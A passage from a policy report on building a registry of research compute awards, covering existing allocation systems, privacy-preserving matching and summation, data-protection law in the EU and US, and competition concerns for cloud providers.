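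### A central confidential database

Programs that don't want to publish could send their records to one operator:

1. A program uploads each award under its own number, soon after making it.
2. The resource provider reports usage under the same number.
3. The operator matches the entries to groups and adds them up.
4. An authorized reviewer searches for a group and sees its awards or only the total.

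Every program has to trust the operator to keep its records safe, and one break-in could expose every program's records. The operator relies on the programs to upload their records on time.

The United States already has a database that holds several programs' allocations. XRAS, the software that handles ACCESS requests, also serves the NAIRR Pilot, the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) and a few others, according to ACCESS's *XRAS*. *XRAS at 10 Years* (Hart et al., 2024) explains that these clients share a single database, partitioned so that each works only with its own records. The website where researchers apply can reach the database only through a fixed set of commands, which let it read and write only that client's data. ACCESS's guide for administrators accordingly offers a history of users and their requests "at your site".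 An administrator at TACC could look up the professor's earlier requests to TACC but not her NAIRR award, though both are in the same database.

Software and contracts create the partition, so removing it would take less engineering than connecting separate databases. Someone would still have to match users across clients, because each client supplies its own user identities. The NAIRR Pilot uses ORCID iDs and ACCESS has its own accounts, so one researcher can appear as two people.

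Persuading the clients is harder. Hart and colleagues report that prospective clients worried about "who had access to and control of client data". NCAR, the first outside client, joined in 2015 and was an easy case because it already took part in XSEDE, the program that preceded ACCESS. NCAR and XSEDE worked out a formal service and data agreement. The University of Illinois signs such agreements because a program that exists only as a set of NSF grants can't sign contracts. The prospective clients were worried about storing their data beside other organizations' data, and a registry would also let those organizations search it.

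XRAS clients pay an annual fee toward servers, storage and staff time, and the XRAS team set up the NAIRR Pilot's version in about a week, mostly with existing features. Software is therefore a small part of the expense for a program that already uses XRAS. Agreements take much longer, judging by the seven years three US agencies spent connecting their grant records.

Hart and colleagues also plan a version that lets a resource provider exchange allocation information with more than one "federation" (a set of machines that share a request process, such as ACCESS or NAIRR). This would help a center whose machine belongs to both, but a NAIRR reviewer would still need permission to see ACCESS awards. Even without the partition, XRAS would show only three of the imaginary lab's six awards, which make up 3 percent of its compute. The Aurora award, which makes up 91 percent, is in the Department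 of Energy's records.

### The COVID-19 consortium

Public centers and cloud companies have used a single request process before, during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes how the White House, the Department of Energy, NSF and IBM set up the consortium within a week in March 2020. It grew to 43 members, including AWS, Google, Microsoft, NASA and the national laboratories, and the members had more than 50,000 GPUs in total.

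Researchers applied through XRAS. Scientists reviewed each proposal for merit, and then a committee of members who were offering machines matched the successful proposals to a supercomputer or a cloud. The researcher signed the host's usual agreement, which typically took a day or two. The consortium reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects. Jeremy Smith's group at the University of Tennessee, for example, used both Google's cloud and Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, to search for drugs. The records of those two grants would normally have been in two unconnected systems, but here one committee made both matches.

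The consortium's members accepted a short statement of intent and never signed a formal partnership agreement. Under the statement, they gave computing for free, at their own risk and with no liability to each other. This let the consortium start quickly but restricted it to open, publishable research, and Brase and colleagues think the restriction reduced its impact on drug development and patient care.

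The consortium knew which projects it had matched, but it lacked the shared usage data a registry also needs, because it had no time to connect its members to a common accounting system. It also had no reason to record credits that companies gave outside the consortium, such as the $20 million Google was offering through Harvard. The consortium is good evidence that cloud companies will join a shared request process for computing they donate in an emergency, but much weaker evidence that they would report their other academic customers in normal times.

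### A lookup service

With a lookup service, the records stay where they are:

1. The NAIRR reviewer enters the professor's identifier and a reason for asking.
2. The service checks that the reviewer has the right to ask, then forwards the request to each program.
3. Each program searches its own records and returns the current awards, or refuses.
4. The service adds up the answers, logs the query and deletes the data.

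If each program kept its own records, a break-in would expose much less than one at a central database, and a program could stop answering queries if it lost confidence in the others. But each program has to trust the query service to check who is asking. The lab being looked up also loses some privacy, because every program that receives the query learns that the lab has applied somewhere else.

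The service's main weakness is that a missing answer can look like a zero. If six programs each respond to 95 percent of queries and their failures are unrelated, a query will get answers from all six only about 74 percent of the time. The results page therefore has to list the programs that failed to answer, and a reviewer should not treat the sum as a total until every program has answered.

*Requirements on data to protect from AAI, community, resource providers and e-infrastructure* (Stevanovic, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015) describes how PRACE, a partnership of European supercomputing centers, shared usage records. Centers could let people fetch records through a web service that returned only what their role allowed, and some centers also exported monthly summaries to a small central database. A compute registry could do the same, keeping totals in one place for routine checks and details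 at each center for cases that need a closer look.

### Puhuri and the EuroHPC Federation Platform

Europe has built much of what a lookup service would need. LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland, has eleven separate bodies giving out its time: ten countries and EuroHPC JU. They manage this with Puhuri, a Nordic and Estonian system that carries allocations from the body that grants them to the center that runs the machine. Puhuri's *Architecture* sets out the steps:

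1. A researcher registers through MyAccessID and receives one identifier.
2. A national body reviews her application in its own system, then sends the approved project to a central service called Puhuri Core.
3. LUMI imports the project's members and amount, and sets up access.
4. LUMI reports the project's usage back.

A researcher with a Finnish and a EuroHPC allocation on LUMI would have both under one identifier. But Puhuri reports to each of the eleven bodies separately, according to Sjostrom (2023). As with XRAS, the records are close together, but the bodies lack permission to see each other's.

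Puhuri runs on Waldur, open-source software developed at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The EuroHPC Federation Platform also uses Waldur for the dashboard that shows users their EuroHPC JU allocations.

The limits of the platform's coverage matter more to a registry than the dashboard:

- **National shares.** The first release is for EuroHPC JU's part of each machine. Boccali and Girone, in *Report on the meeting with the EuroHPC Federation Platform, and perspectives*, expected that the platform could later extend to the countries' shares.
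- **Older projects.** The April 2026 release left these out.
- **Some machines.** According to LUMI's *EuroHPC Federation Platform*, the first release would reach most of the systems in production, while the team was still seeking agreements with other hosting centers.
- **AI Factories.** These centers, which provide AI computing and support to companies and researchers, come in later releases, according to EuroHPC JU. Öster put them in the release planned for the last quarter of 2026.

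None of these plans connects the platform to AWS or Google credits. The platform would show the Finnish colleague's award, which supplies 6 percent of the imaginary lab's compute.

EuroHPC JU is paying just under €20 million for the platform, according to *Paving the Way for the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2024), and work runs from January 2025 to December 2029. That money also covers a common login, a software catalog, data transfer tools and a help desk, so a lookup service alone should cost far less. Still, the price suggests that connecting machines that weren't designed to work together takes a lot of effort.

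Boccali and Girone, who met the platform's team on behalf of particle physicists, concluded that it has "no strong mandate to be prescriptive towards the centers". Each center decides whether to offer a service. In *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (EFP)* (2026), Lanzanova lists another difficulty, which is that the centers had many unwritten rules and procedures that came to light only as the work went on. EuroHPC JU still has to negotiate with the centers even though it helped pay for their machines. A registry that included Amazon would start with less influence over its members than EuroHPC JU has over the centers.

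### Records that the researcher shares

Instead of connecting programs to each other, a registry could let each researcher carry her own record. ORCID profiles already have a section for this, called "research resources", and XRAS can fill it in:

1. The researcher signs in with her ORCID iD and gives the program permission to update her profile.
2. The program makes an award.
3. XRAS posts the project's title, number and dates, the machine, and the organizations that allocated and host it.
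4. A reviewer at another program reads the profile.

The program has to be an ORCID member, identify itself and each resource provider with a code such as a ROR ID, and have a public page for each machine. It also chooses which kinds of project to post. The separate entries for the allocating program and the host would help a registry avoid counting one award twice. Hart (2025), in *PIDs and NSF Computational Resources*, recalls asking ORCID to distinguish the two during its 2018 pilot.

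XRAS has posted thousands of XSEDE and ACCESS projects to researchers' ORCID records, but Hart notes that "not all users grant permission". An empty section could mean that a professor has no awards, that she refused permission, or that her program doesn't post to ORCID. The labs with the most to hide can also refuse. A registry could estimate how many labs are missing from national statistics, but that estimate wouldn't help anyone vet a particular lab.

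An ORCID entry has no field for the amount of computing, but it does carry a project number. Under ORCID's guidance, that number should ideally lead to a public page, where the program could list the hours. More ambitiously, every program could give researchers a digitally signed statement of each award to attach to their next application. Changing 500,000 node-hours to 50,000 would invalidate the signature.

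This design is cheap and requires the researcher to trust only the programs she already deals with, but it fails if she leaves the statement out. To catch omissions, a reviewer needs a second source, and for direct cloud credits only the cloud provider has one.

### Finding a match without showing the lists

*Private set intersection* lets organizations find out which entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Google has deployed a version of it to measure advertising. *Private Intersection-Sum Protocols with Applications to Attributing Aggregate Ad Conversions* describes its method as "double masking". Two parties each disguise the entries with a secret key, and matching entries end up with the same disguise.

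The idea extends to three programs and a *collector*, an independent body that receives the result but has no list of its own. Suppose NAIRR, INCITE and AWS each record the ORCID iD of the professor who heads the lab.

1. Each program turns every iD into a number by a public rule, raises it to the power of its secret key, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime number.
2. It shuffles its masked list and sends it to the second program, which applies its own key in the same way, and then to the third.
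3. The third program sends the finished list to the collector.
4. The collector looks for numbers that appear on more than one list.

The order of the keys doesn't matter, because *(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ*. In a toy example, the prime is 23, the keys are 3 for NAIRR, 5 for INCITE and 7 for AWS, and the professor's iD becomes the number 5.

| Whose list | Order of keys | After one key | After two | After three |
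|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | 3, 5, 7 | 10 | 19 | 15 |
| INCITE | 5, 7, 3 | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| AWS | 7, 3, 5 | 17 | 14 | 15 |

The collector sees 15 on all three lists and knows that one person has awards from all three programs, but not who that person is. A real system uses numbers so large that nobody can work backward from them to a key.

In *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector*, Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues (2025) designed a stronger system with a government organization that links citizens' tax, employment and health data. The collector can also decrypt the records of the people who match, who appear under pseudonyms. The system stays secure even if the data providers pool what they learn, as long as they follow the procedure. It is also secure against a dishonest collector that isn't colluding with any provider.

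In their design, the collector can open a record only if the person is on every provider's list, which is a problem for a registry. If the professor had awards from NAIRR and INCITE but none from AWS, the collector would learn nothing about her. The programs could repeat the process for each pair, but that would take three extra runs for three programs and 15 for six. The system also needs identical identifiers on every list. Verslype and colleagues note that approximate matching on details such as names and birthdays takes considerably more computing and communication.

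### Adding up awards in secret

A match doesn't show how much computing the lab has. *Secure summation* does, without revealing any single award. *Scalable Multi-Database Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage using Counting Bloom Filters* (2017) explains the basic method, in which a coordinator starts with a random number and each party adds its own value before passing the sum on. With the imaginary lab's awards in H100-hours, it would go like this:

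1. The coordinator picks 7,300,000 and sends it to INCITE.
2. INCITE adds the lab's 600,000 and sends 7,900,000 to NAIRR.
3. NAIRR adds 15,000 and sends 7,915,000 to AWS.
4. AWS adds 1,250 and returns 7,916,250 to the coordinator.
5. The coordinator subtracts 7,300,000, which leaves 616,250.

No program has seen another's figure. But the basic method fails if two programs collude. INCITE knows what it sent to NAIRR, and AWS knows what NAIRR sent on, so together they could subtract the first number from the second and find NAIRR's 15,000. The same paper proposes extended versions to reduce this risk. With only two programs, the method would hide nothing, since each could subtract its own award from the total to find the other's.

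Employers in Boston already submit confidential payroll figures to a calculation of this general kind, which the Boston Women's Workforce Council uses to measure the local wage gap every two years. The software splits each employer's data into many pieces and masks them with random numbers, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gap fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. Massachusetts now uses the university's technology for payroll data that larger companies statewide must submit every year, according to Boston University's *From Data to Policy*.

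The Boston project shows that companies will contribute sensitive records when nobody else can read them, which is encouraging for sharing records of cloud credits. But it produces an average across many employers, while a program vetting the professor wants a figure for one lab. The usual safeguards block queries that specific. Google warns that carefully chosen inputs to *Private Join and Compute*, its open-source software for matching records and adding up their values, can expose individual entries. It suggests stopping the calculation if there are too few matches, as there always will be in a search for one professor.

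A calculation that reveals only whether the lab's total is above the trigger suits vetting better. The programs would have to fix the trigger in advance and limit repeat queries. Otherwise a reviewer could keep changing the trigger and find any total up to about a million hours exactly with 20 answers.

Encryption also hides mistakes. If AWS entered $5,000 instead of 1,250 hours, nobody would see the entry to catch the wrong unit. Some of the software is free, but each program would need specialists to install it and staff to check its own figures before every run. That expense is hard to justify for INCITE's awards, which are already public, but makes more sense for a handful of cloud companies.

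### Rules for using the registry

Every design except the public list needs rules on access, and all five need rules on how reviewers may use a total. Some precedents come from PRACE and from EGI, a European federation of computing centers with a central usage database.

PRACE had four levels of access to records. Users saw their own records, PIs saw their projects, center staff saw detailed records when they needed them, and managers saw summaries. EGI let only authorized staff at its data center see individual job records. Other people saw pseudonyms, which only managers appointed by the user's research community could link to names. A compute registry could similarly limit queries to named staff at a program where the lab has an open application. It should log each query and the reason for it, and let the researcher see the log unless there is an active safety investigation.

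**When to query, and what raises a flag.** The answers depend on the registry's purpose:

| Purpose | When to query | What the reviewer sees | What raises a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate work | Before making the award | Titles, abstracts and dates | A similar project, once an expert has read both |
| Sharing time fairly | After scientific review, before setting the amount | The lab's total as a broad range | Nothing automatic; the committee weighs it against need |
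| Safety vetting | Before an award or supplement in a chosen field | Whether the total passes the trigger | A total above that field's trigger |

The total used for vetting should include the new request and any unused hours, because both add to what the lab will be able to run. The 2023 executive order implied a threshold of about 130,000 H100-hours for models trained on DNA sequences. If a lab training such models has 60,000 hours from INCITE and 40,000 from NAIRR, and asks NAIRR for 50,000 more, NAIRR's own records would show only 90,000 hours, but the registry would show 150,000 and flag the request.

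Reviewers should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, not as an automatic refusal. The program could ask the lab how its awards fit together, send the project to a safety specialist, or release the hours in stages. It should not pass the total to other agencies or use it to judge the quality of the science. PRACE shared data with other infrastructures only under an agreement that the user had also accepted.

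EGI's *Grid Policy on the Handling of User-Level Job Accounting Data* (2010) requires the central database to delete or anonymize personal details within 18 months of receiving them. Counting from receipt works for finished jobs but not for awards, because a postdoc's three-year ACCESS project would disappear from the registry halfway through. A registry should count the 18 months from the end of the allocation and then keep only anonymous statistics. It should take care with small groups, whose members can be recognizable even without names.

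Retention limits are harder to follow than to set. Gordon (2012), in *User Accounting Data Retention*, told EGI's users that the database had been storing their identities for longer than it should. DESY, a German research center, doesn't delete its accounting logs, partly because it needs reports going back more than five years and partly because some of its software makes deletion very difficult. The builder of a registry should therefore test deletion before loading real records.

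**How to appeal.** EGI's users have a right to see their own records and to have them corrected if they can prove a mistake. That burden is too heavy when a registry has confused two people, because a professor may have no way to prove that a stranger's award isn't hers. The program that supplied the entry should have to show that it belongs to her. The program she applied to should tell her about a flag before it decides, give her perhaps ten working days to respond, and hold the hours in reserve in the meantime. She should also be able to take the dispute to someone who did not review her application. Any correction has to reach the program that made the error, because if the registry's operator fixes only its own copy, the next upload will bring the mistake back.

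## Personal data and the legal authority to share it

Most allocation records name a person, so a program needs the legal authority to share them before it uploads any. European Union law covers almost every organization that holds a researcher's details. The main US privacy statutes cover federal agencies and cloud companies but probably not many university databases. This uneven coverage makes some exchanges easy and unexpectedly blocks others.

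### What a combined record reveals

Under EU law, *personal data* means any information about an identified or identifiable person. A record of an award in a professor's name is personal data, and so is one with only her ORCID iD, because anyone can look up whose it is. A university's total allocation usually isn't personal data, unless the university has only one AI lab.

Each award reveals little on its own. INCITE's list shows time on Aurora for a model of molecules, EuroHPC JU's list shows the Finnish colleague's project, and the student's application to AWS describes a benchmark. Together, with their dates, these records would show a rival what the lab is training, who is helping and roughly when to expect results, perhaps long before a paper appears. The total would also reveal the lab's scale, since 661,875 H100-hours equal about 76 H100s running all year. Usage logs would reveal more,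 because a sudden drop in use could mean that an experiment had failed or a student had left.

EU law has no general exemption for published personal data, so an organization that copies names from public lists into a new database needs its own legal justification. American judges have also treated a compilation as more intrusive than its parts. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court found a privacy interest in an FBI summary of a man's criminal record, even though the events in it were a matter of public record. Supporters of a registry can reply that public lists already show nearly all of the imaginary lab's compute. This is a good reply for a list of large awards, because supercomputer awards are far less sensitive than arrests. It doesn't apply to team members, usage logs and small cloud credits, which programs mostly don't publish and a registry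 would add.

European lawmakers are reconsidering parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymization (replacing names with codes). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that talks in the European Parliament paused over a split in its largest group. For now, the GDPR covers the professor's record even if a code replaces her name, as long as the registry can trace the code back to her.

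### Who controls the records in Europe

The *controller* is the organization that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is accountable for that use. If the Finnish colleague's award is on LUMI, her records have several controllers under two different laws.

| Controller | Records | Law | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC JU | Applications and awards for its share of the machines | Regulation 2018/1725 | European Data Protection Supervisor |
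| LUMI's partners | User accounts and usage logs | Mainly GDPR | National authorities |
| GÉANT | MyAccessID login | GDPR | National authority |

EuroHPC JU's *Privacy Policy* explains that the organization follows Regulation 2018/1725 because it is an EU body. National centers follow GDPR. The two laws are similar in most respects, but they differ on a point that matters for a registry, described below. A registry could involve many controllers, because a single European login, MyAccessID, already works for 36 services on GÉANT's list, including test versions. GÉANT links to a privacy notice for all but one of them.

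Several organizations can share the role of controller. The LUMI Consortium's *Privacy notice for processing of user data on the LUMI Service* (2021) names partners in 11 countries as *joint controllers*. A researcher can write to one contact point, and whoever receives her request must forward it to the partners concerned. The European Commission describes a similar arrangement among the EU bodies that use its funding portal. A registry's members could copy either arrangement.

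LUMI's notice already allows accounting data and users' profiles to go to EuroHPC JU, other bodies that allocate LUMI's time, funders and the user's home organization. The notice doesn't specify whether each body gets only its own users' records, and Puhuri reports to each body separately, so the arrangement seems close to a shared registry but may not amount to one. The University of Tartu's *Terms of Use of the Puhuri statistics webpage* describes a more limited kind of sharing already in operation, a site that gives national allocators statistics on the computing used through Puhuri.

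### Finding a legal basis

A controller needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Supercomputing centers often rely on their agreement with the user. GRNET's *Privacy Statement on the protection of personal data*, from the Greek national center, gives contract as the basis for handling applications, and Cineca (2024), the Italian center, relies on the researcher's request for access. This covers opening an account and running jobs, but not sharing the researcher's data with another program, because Cineca can supply her computing without doing so.

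For uses that the contract doesn't cover, the LUMI Consortium relies on *legitimate interests*, which a controller has to weigh against the rights of the person concerned. These uses include preventing misuse and transferring data between partners for accounting and allocation. A cloud company could make the same argument for sharing records in Europe. EuroHPC JU can't, because Regulation 2018/1725 contains no such basis. GDPR doesn't let public authorities use it for their official tasks, and some national centers may count as public authorities, so some members of a registry may not be able to rely on it as LUMI does.

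A program can rely on a researcher's *consent* to share her data only if she is free to refuse. She isn't free to refuse if she would lose computing time she needs, so a public program can't safely make consent a condition of an award. Consent works for posting awards to ORCID profiles because a researcher who declines loses nothing, though the profiles will then be missing some awards.

The remaining option is a *public task*, meaning a job that EU or national law gives to the controller. EuroHPC JU could plausibly treat checking for duplicate awards as part of managing its computing time. It would have more trouble arguing that its job includes reviewing the safety of computing that other organizations provide. The most reliable solution would be a short provision in EU law that names the registry's purpose, fields and users. Passing one would take years, but it would cover EuroHPC JU and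 the national centers without depending on each researcher's permission.

### Vetting as a new use of old records

Programs collected their records to choose projects and account for machine time. Both regulations prohibit later uses incompatible with the original purpose. To decide whether a later use is compatible, a controller considers how closely the two purposes are linked, what the researcher would have expected, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect her, and which safeguards apply.

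Statistical use passes this test most easily, since both regulations treat it as compatible when suitable safeguards are in place. A search for duplicate awards should usually pass too, because applicants expect a program to ask who else supports the same work. Safety vetting is much harder to justify. The professor's Finnish colleague described her project for scientific review, and she would hardly expect another program to total her hours and delay her next award.

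LUMI's notice lists preventing fraud and other crime among its purposes, and GRNET may share data with government authorities in some circumstances, such as when the law requires it. A center might cite such terms to argue that supercomputer users have always expected security checks. The terms would support investigating suspicious jobs on the center's own machine, but they don't obviously support counting the compute that every ordinary user holds elsewhere.

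Programs could largely avoid the problem by stating on their application forms that they will use the data for vetting, and by leaving older awards out of the registry. The EuroHPC Federation Platform opened with new projects only, so its forms would be a good place to start. The statement would settle only the question of purpose, and the program would still need a legal basis.

### What researchers could demand

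European researchers can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. EuroHPC JU gives itself a month to respond, plus another two for complicated requests. A dispute over a false match could therefore take three months, half the length of a six-month AI award, so a registry would need a faster deadline.

Researchers can also *object* when a controller relies on a public task or legitimate interests. The controller must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the researcher's. A program could probably show such reasons if a lab's compute use exceeds the threshold for models trained on DNA, but less easily if a committee only wants the lab's total to help it allocate computing time. A lab with something to hide could also object, so the registry would have to mark where data is missing.

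The registry would need its own retention limit too, because the centers' limits vary widely. Cineca keeps a user's data for two years after the username expires and GRNET for up to ten years. The LUMI Consortium keeps project and accounting records until two years after LUMI shuts down. Deleting names 18 months after an allocation ends, as proposed earlier, would normally fall within all three limits.

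### The farm-subsidy ruling and public lists

The closest European precedent for a public compute list is a case about farm subsidies. EU rules required each country to run a searchable website with every recipient's name, municipality and postcode, and the exact amount received each year. A farming partnership and a farmer sued the German state of Hesse to keep their details off the website. In *Volker und Markus Schecke and Eifert* (2010), the Court of Justice of the EU struck down the rules as they applied to individuals.

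The Court found that publishing a name beside an exact amount interferes with a person's private life, even if the money supports a business. Hesse argued that the farmers had consented by filling in a form that mentioned publication, but the Court held that the form only informed them of it. The Court accepted that taxpayers have a right to know how governments spend public money, and that the website helped to inform them.

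The Court struck down the rules for individuals because they went further than necessary. Lawmakers had not considered a less intrusive list, such as one that limited which people were named by how much aid they received, how often or for how long. Several governments objected that a threshold would make taxpayers think only big farms received subsidies. The Court answered that the website could add information about the other recipients. It upheld the rules for companies and other legal persons, which already have heavier disclosure duties. EU lawmakers brought back publication by name in 2013, with an exemption for small recipients.

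A European list of compute awards would have much the same aim as publishing farm subsidies, because the public pays for the machines. It would intrude less on privacy, since node-hours are not personal income, whereas the farmers said subsidies made up 30 to 70 percent of theirs. But the Court refused to exclude professional activities from private life, and a list combining every program's awards would reveal more about a researcher than any single program's list does now.

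A careful design would name PIs only for large awards and report the rest as totals by institution and field. With a cutoff of 100,000 H100-hours per award, the registry would name the PIs for the imaginary lab's INCITE and EuroHPC awards but not for the other four. Those two awards supply 97 percent of the lab's compute, so the public would lose very little information, and the postdoc and the student would not be named.

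The ruling applies less directly to a confidential registry. Skouris explains in *The Court of Justice in 2010* that the interference arose because anyone could open the website. Restricting access to a few reviewers would reduce the intrusion, but the program would still have to show that it needed each piece of information. If a yes-or-no answer is enough to decide whether a lab needs a safety review, the program would struggle to justify showing the reviewer every award.

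### The US Privacy Act and university databases

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that a federal agency keeps on individuals and looks up by name or another personal identifier. The agency must publish a notice for each system of records, as The Conference Board's *Sharing Federal Data Across Agencies Raises Privacy and Oversight Concerns* describes. The agency can't disclose a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies.

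The most useful exception for a registry is a *routine use*, which the agency lists in its notice and which must be compatible with the reason it collected the data. The compatibility requirement resembles the European test, except that agencies write their own lists of routine uses. NSF's standard notice to grant applicants already allows NSF to share proposal information with other agencies to coordinate programs. Unlike GDPR, which applies regardless of citizenship or residency status, the act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so a PhD student on a visa has no rights under it.

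Whether the act applies to a university depends largely on the kind of agreement it has with the government. The act covers contractors that run a system of records to carry out an agency's function, but universities that work under NSF awards normally have grants or cooperative agreements instead. It therefore probably doesn't cover the files of ACCESS, the Buffalo metrics team or the new NAIRR operations center, although it would cover a copy that NSF kept and searched by name. The XRAS contracts support this reading, because clients sign them with the University of Illinois, not NSF.

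The act could apply to INCITE's records, even though it doesn't apply to similar records at ACCESS, because contractors run Argonne and Oak Ridge for the Department of Energy. A university outside the act must still follow state law and honor its agreements with clients and its promises to applicants, including ACCESS's promise to keep applications confidential.

In 1988, Congress added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to decide who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover payments. The agencies need a written agreement approved by a review board at each agency. Before they cut off a benefit, they must normally verify the match independently and give the person a chance to contest it.

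A lab that lost computing time because of a match could argue that free machine hours are a federal benefit. That argument looks weak because the law defines these benefits as assistance to individuals in the form of payments, grants or loans, while public programs usually provide computing for an institution's research project. Matches that produce only anonymous statistics are exempt regardless. A registry could still adopt the independent check voluntarily, alongside the advance warning suggested earlier.

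### The 2025 order on information silos

The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) has since directed agencies to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse, and to let agencies share and combine those records. It also required agencies to withdraw guidance that hindered this sharing and to review their Privacy Act notices.

The order applies only as far as existing law allows, so it doesn't repeal the Privacy Act. An agency can cite it when adding a routine use or dropping an internal restriction. The order helps justify a search for duplicate support, since paying twice for the same work is a form of waste, but it offers little help with safety vetting or fair sharing. A bill introduced in December 2025 would make the order a statute, according to congress.wiki's *Eliminating Information Silos Act of 2025*. If the bill were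 also limited to what other laws allow, it might change less than its title suggests.

For a registry at a state university, the order may be more of a risk than a help. It calls for "comprehensive data" from state programs that receive federal funding, including data held in third-party databases. It doesn't define "state program", so federal officials could read the term to cover an NSF-funded registry and ask for all of its records.

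Critics of the order worry about this kind of reuse. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, accepts that sharing can bring benefits but warns of surveillance, misuse and security breaches. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the order helps deportations while harming privacy. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026) describes immigration enforcement merging its data with tax, Social Security and health records. A foreign student's visa file already gives immigration officials her name and university, but a compute award would probably add her collaborators abroad and the subject of her unpublished work.

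### Cloud records and state universities

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies to companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Its strongest protections cover the contents of customers' files, which a registry doesn't need. A company may share other customer records, such as names and amounts of compute used, with a private party, but it may share them with a government body only with the customer's consent, under a subpoena or other legal process, or in a few exceptional cases such as an emergency.

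"Government" includes state agencies, and courts may well treat a state university as a state agency. Most of the likely American hosts for a registry are at state universities. The San Diego Supercomputer Center is part of the University of California, the University of Illinois signs the agreements for XRAS, and the Buffalo team belongs to the State University of New York.

| Who asks AWS for the student's record | Without her consent or legal process | With her consent |
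|---|---|---|
| NSF or the Department of Energy | No, outside the exceptions | Yes |
| A state university | Probably the same | Yes |
| A private university or nonprofit | The act allows it, but a contract may not | Yes |

Having a private nonprofit run the registry might not avoid the restriction. NSF would probably pay for it, and NAIRR's reviewers would use the answers, so a court might treat the nonprofit as a channel to the government. The nonprofit could reply that the act limits what AWS discloses, not what an independent recipient does afterward. That defense would weaken the more closely NSF directed the nonprofit's work.

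AWS could avoid the dispute by asking for consent. It could add a box to its application for research credits, with a short description of what it would send and to whom. The customer has to agree, so the student could consent for her own account, but the university might have to consent for an account it holds centrally. AWS could probably make consent a condition of free credits for an American student. In Europe, consent might not count as freely given if a researcher had to tick the box to receive the credits.

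### The fewest fields for each purpose

Both European regulations require *data minimization*, which means collecting no more than the purpose needs. It would be a sensible rule for an American registry too, since the Privacy Act may not protect records at a university. The fields depend on the purpose:

| Purpose | Keep | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate work | PI's identifier, award number, title, abstract, dates | Amount, usage, team members |
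| Sharing time fairly | Group code, award number, lab's share of the hours, dates | Title, abstract, names |
| Safety vetting | Verified identifier for the PI, award number, subject category, hours available, dates | Abstract and team list, unless a flag leads to a review |
| National statistics | Institution, field, career stage, hours, whether the application succeeded | Names, identifiers, titles |
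| Public list | PI, institution, machine, amount and dates for large awards | Small awards, usage, team members |

ORCID's format for research resources comes close to what a search for duplicates needs. It requires a title and an award identifier, but makes the dates optional and has no field for an abstract.

Lists of lab members are the hardest data to minimize, because every lab total depends on them. Each university could keep its own list and give every lab a code. A student applying for AWS credits would enter her lab's code, and AWS would report the credits under that code without her name. A reviewer would then have to ask the university whether a student had entered the wrong code.

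## Competition law and the confidentiality of cloud customers

A cloud company could refuse to join a registry even if its customers agreed to share their records. Lists of customers and the credits they receive are commercially valuable, and sharing them with rivals can break competition law. Most of the legal risk arises when one cloud company can see another's records, so a registry that only public programs can query avoids much of it.

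### Why a cloud company might refuse

Cloud companies give away credits partly to win future customers. A student who learns to run experiments on AWS may keep using it when she starts her own lab or company, because moving code and data to another cloud takes work. Google's sales staff could use a list of labs with AWS credits, and the dates those credits end, to decide which labs to approach and when.

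Records of paid computing, which a safety reviewer would also need, are even more sensitive because large customers often negotiate discounts. If a record shows that a university paid $100,000 for 40,000 H100-hours, anyone can work out that it pays $2.50 an hour. A rival provider could then offer $2.40, and other customers could demand the same discount. A registry can avoid this by collecting only the hours for paid work, though it then can't check those hours against the price.

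A cloud company may also have promised confidentiality in its contracts. It could change the terms for new credits fairly easily, but it would have to renegotiate older contracts with universities one at a time. Heim and colleagues add that closer oversight of customers could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

Providers' billing records already let them count a customer's computing, so they can't claim to lack that data. But according to Heim and colleagues, they can't confirm what a model learned from, or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities, without the customer's code and data. Some cloud services encrypt data while the chip is processing it, so that the provider can't read it. These limits are a good reason not to require cloud companies to judge a lab's science, but they do little to justify withholding the lab's name and the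 number of computing hours it used.

### How shared records could shrink free credits

Suppose two cloud companies each think a promising lab is worth up to $30,000 in credits, because it will probably become a paying customer. Neither knows what the other will offer, so both offer close to $30,000. Then they join a registry where each can look up the other's awards, and one cuts its offer to $10,000. The other could win more labs by staying at $30,000, but it knows its rival would notice and raise its offers again. If it cuts to $10,000 too, both companies attract about as many labs as before and save $20,000 on each. Researchers then lose two-thirds of their free computing, even though the companies never discussed credits.

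The danger is smaller where a company publishes a low limit, as Google does with its $5,000 awards, because rivals already know the most a lab can get. It is greater for AWS's faculty awards, which have no limit.

### The tests in European and American law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Neither law bans every exchange of information. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that sharing price data can make a market more competitive, and that the main factors to examine are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

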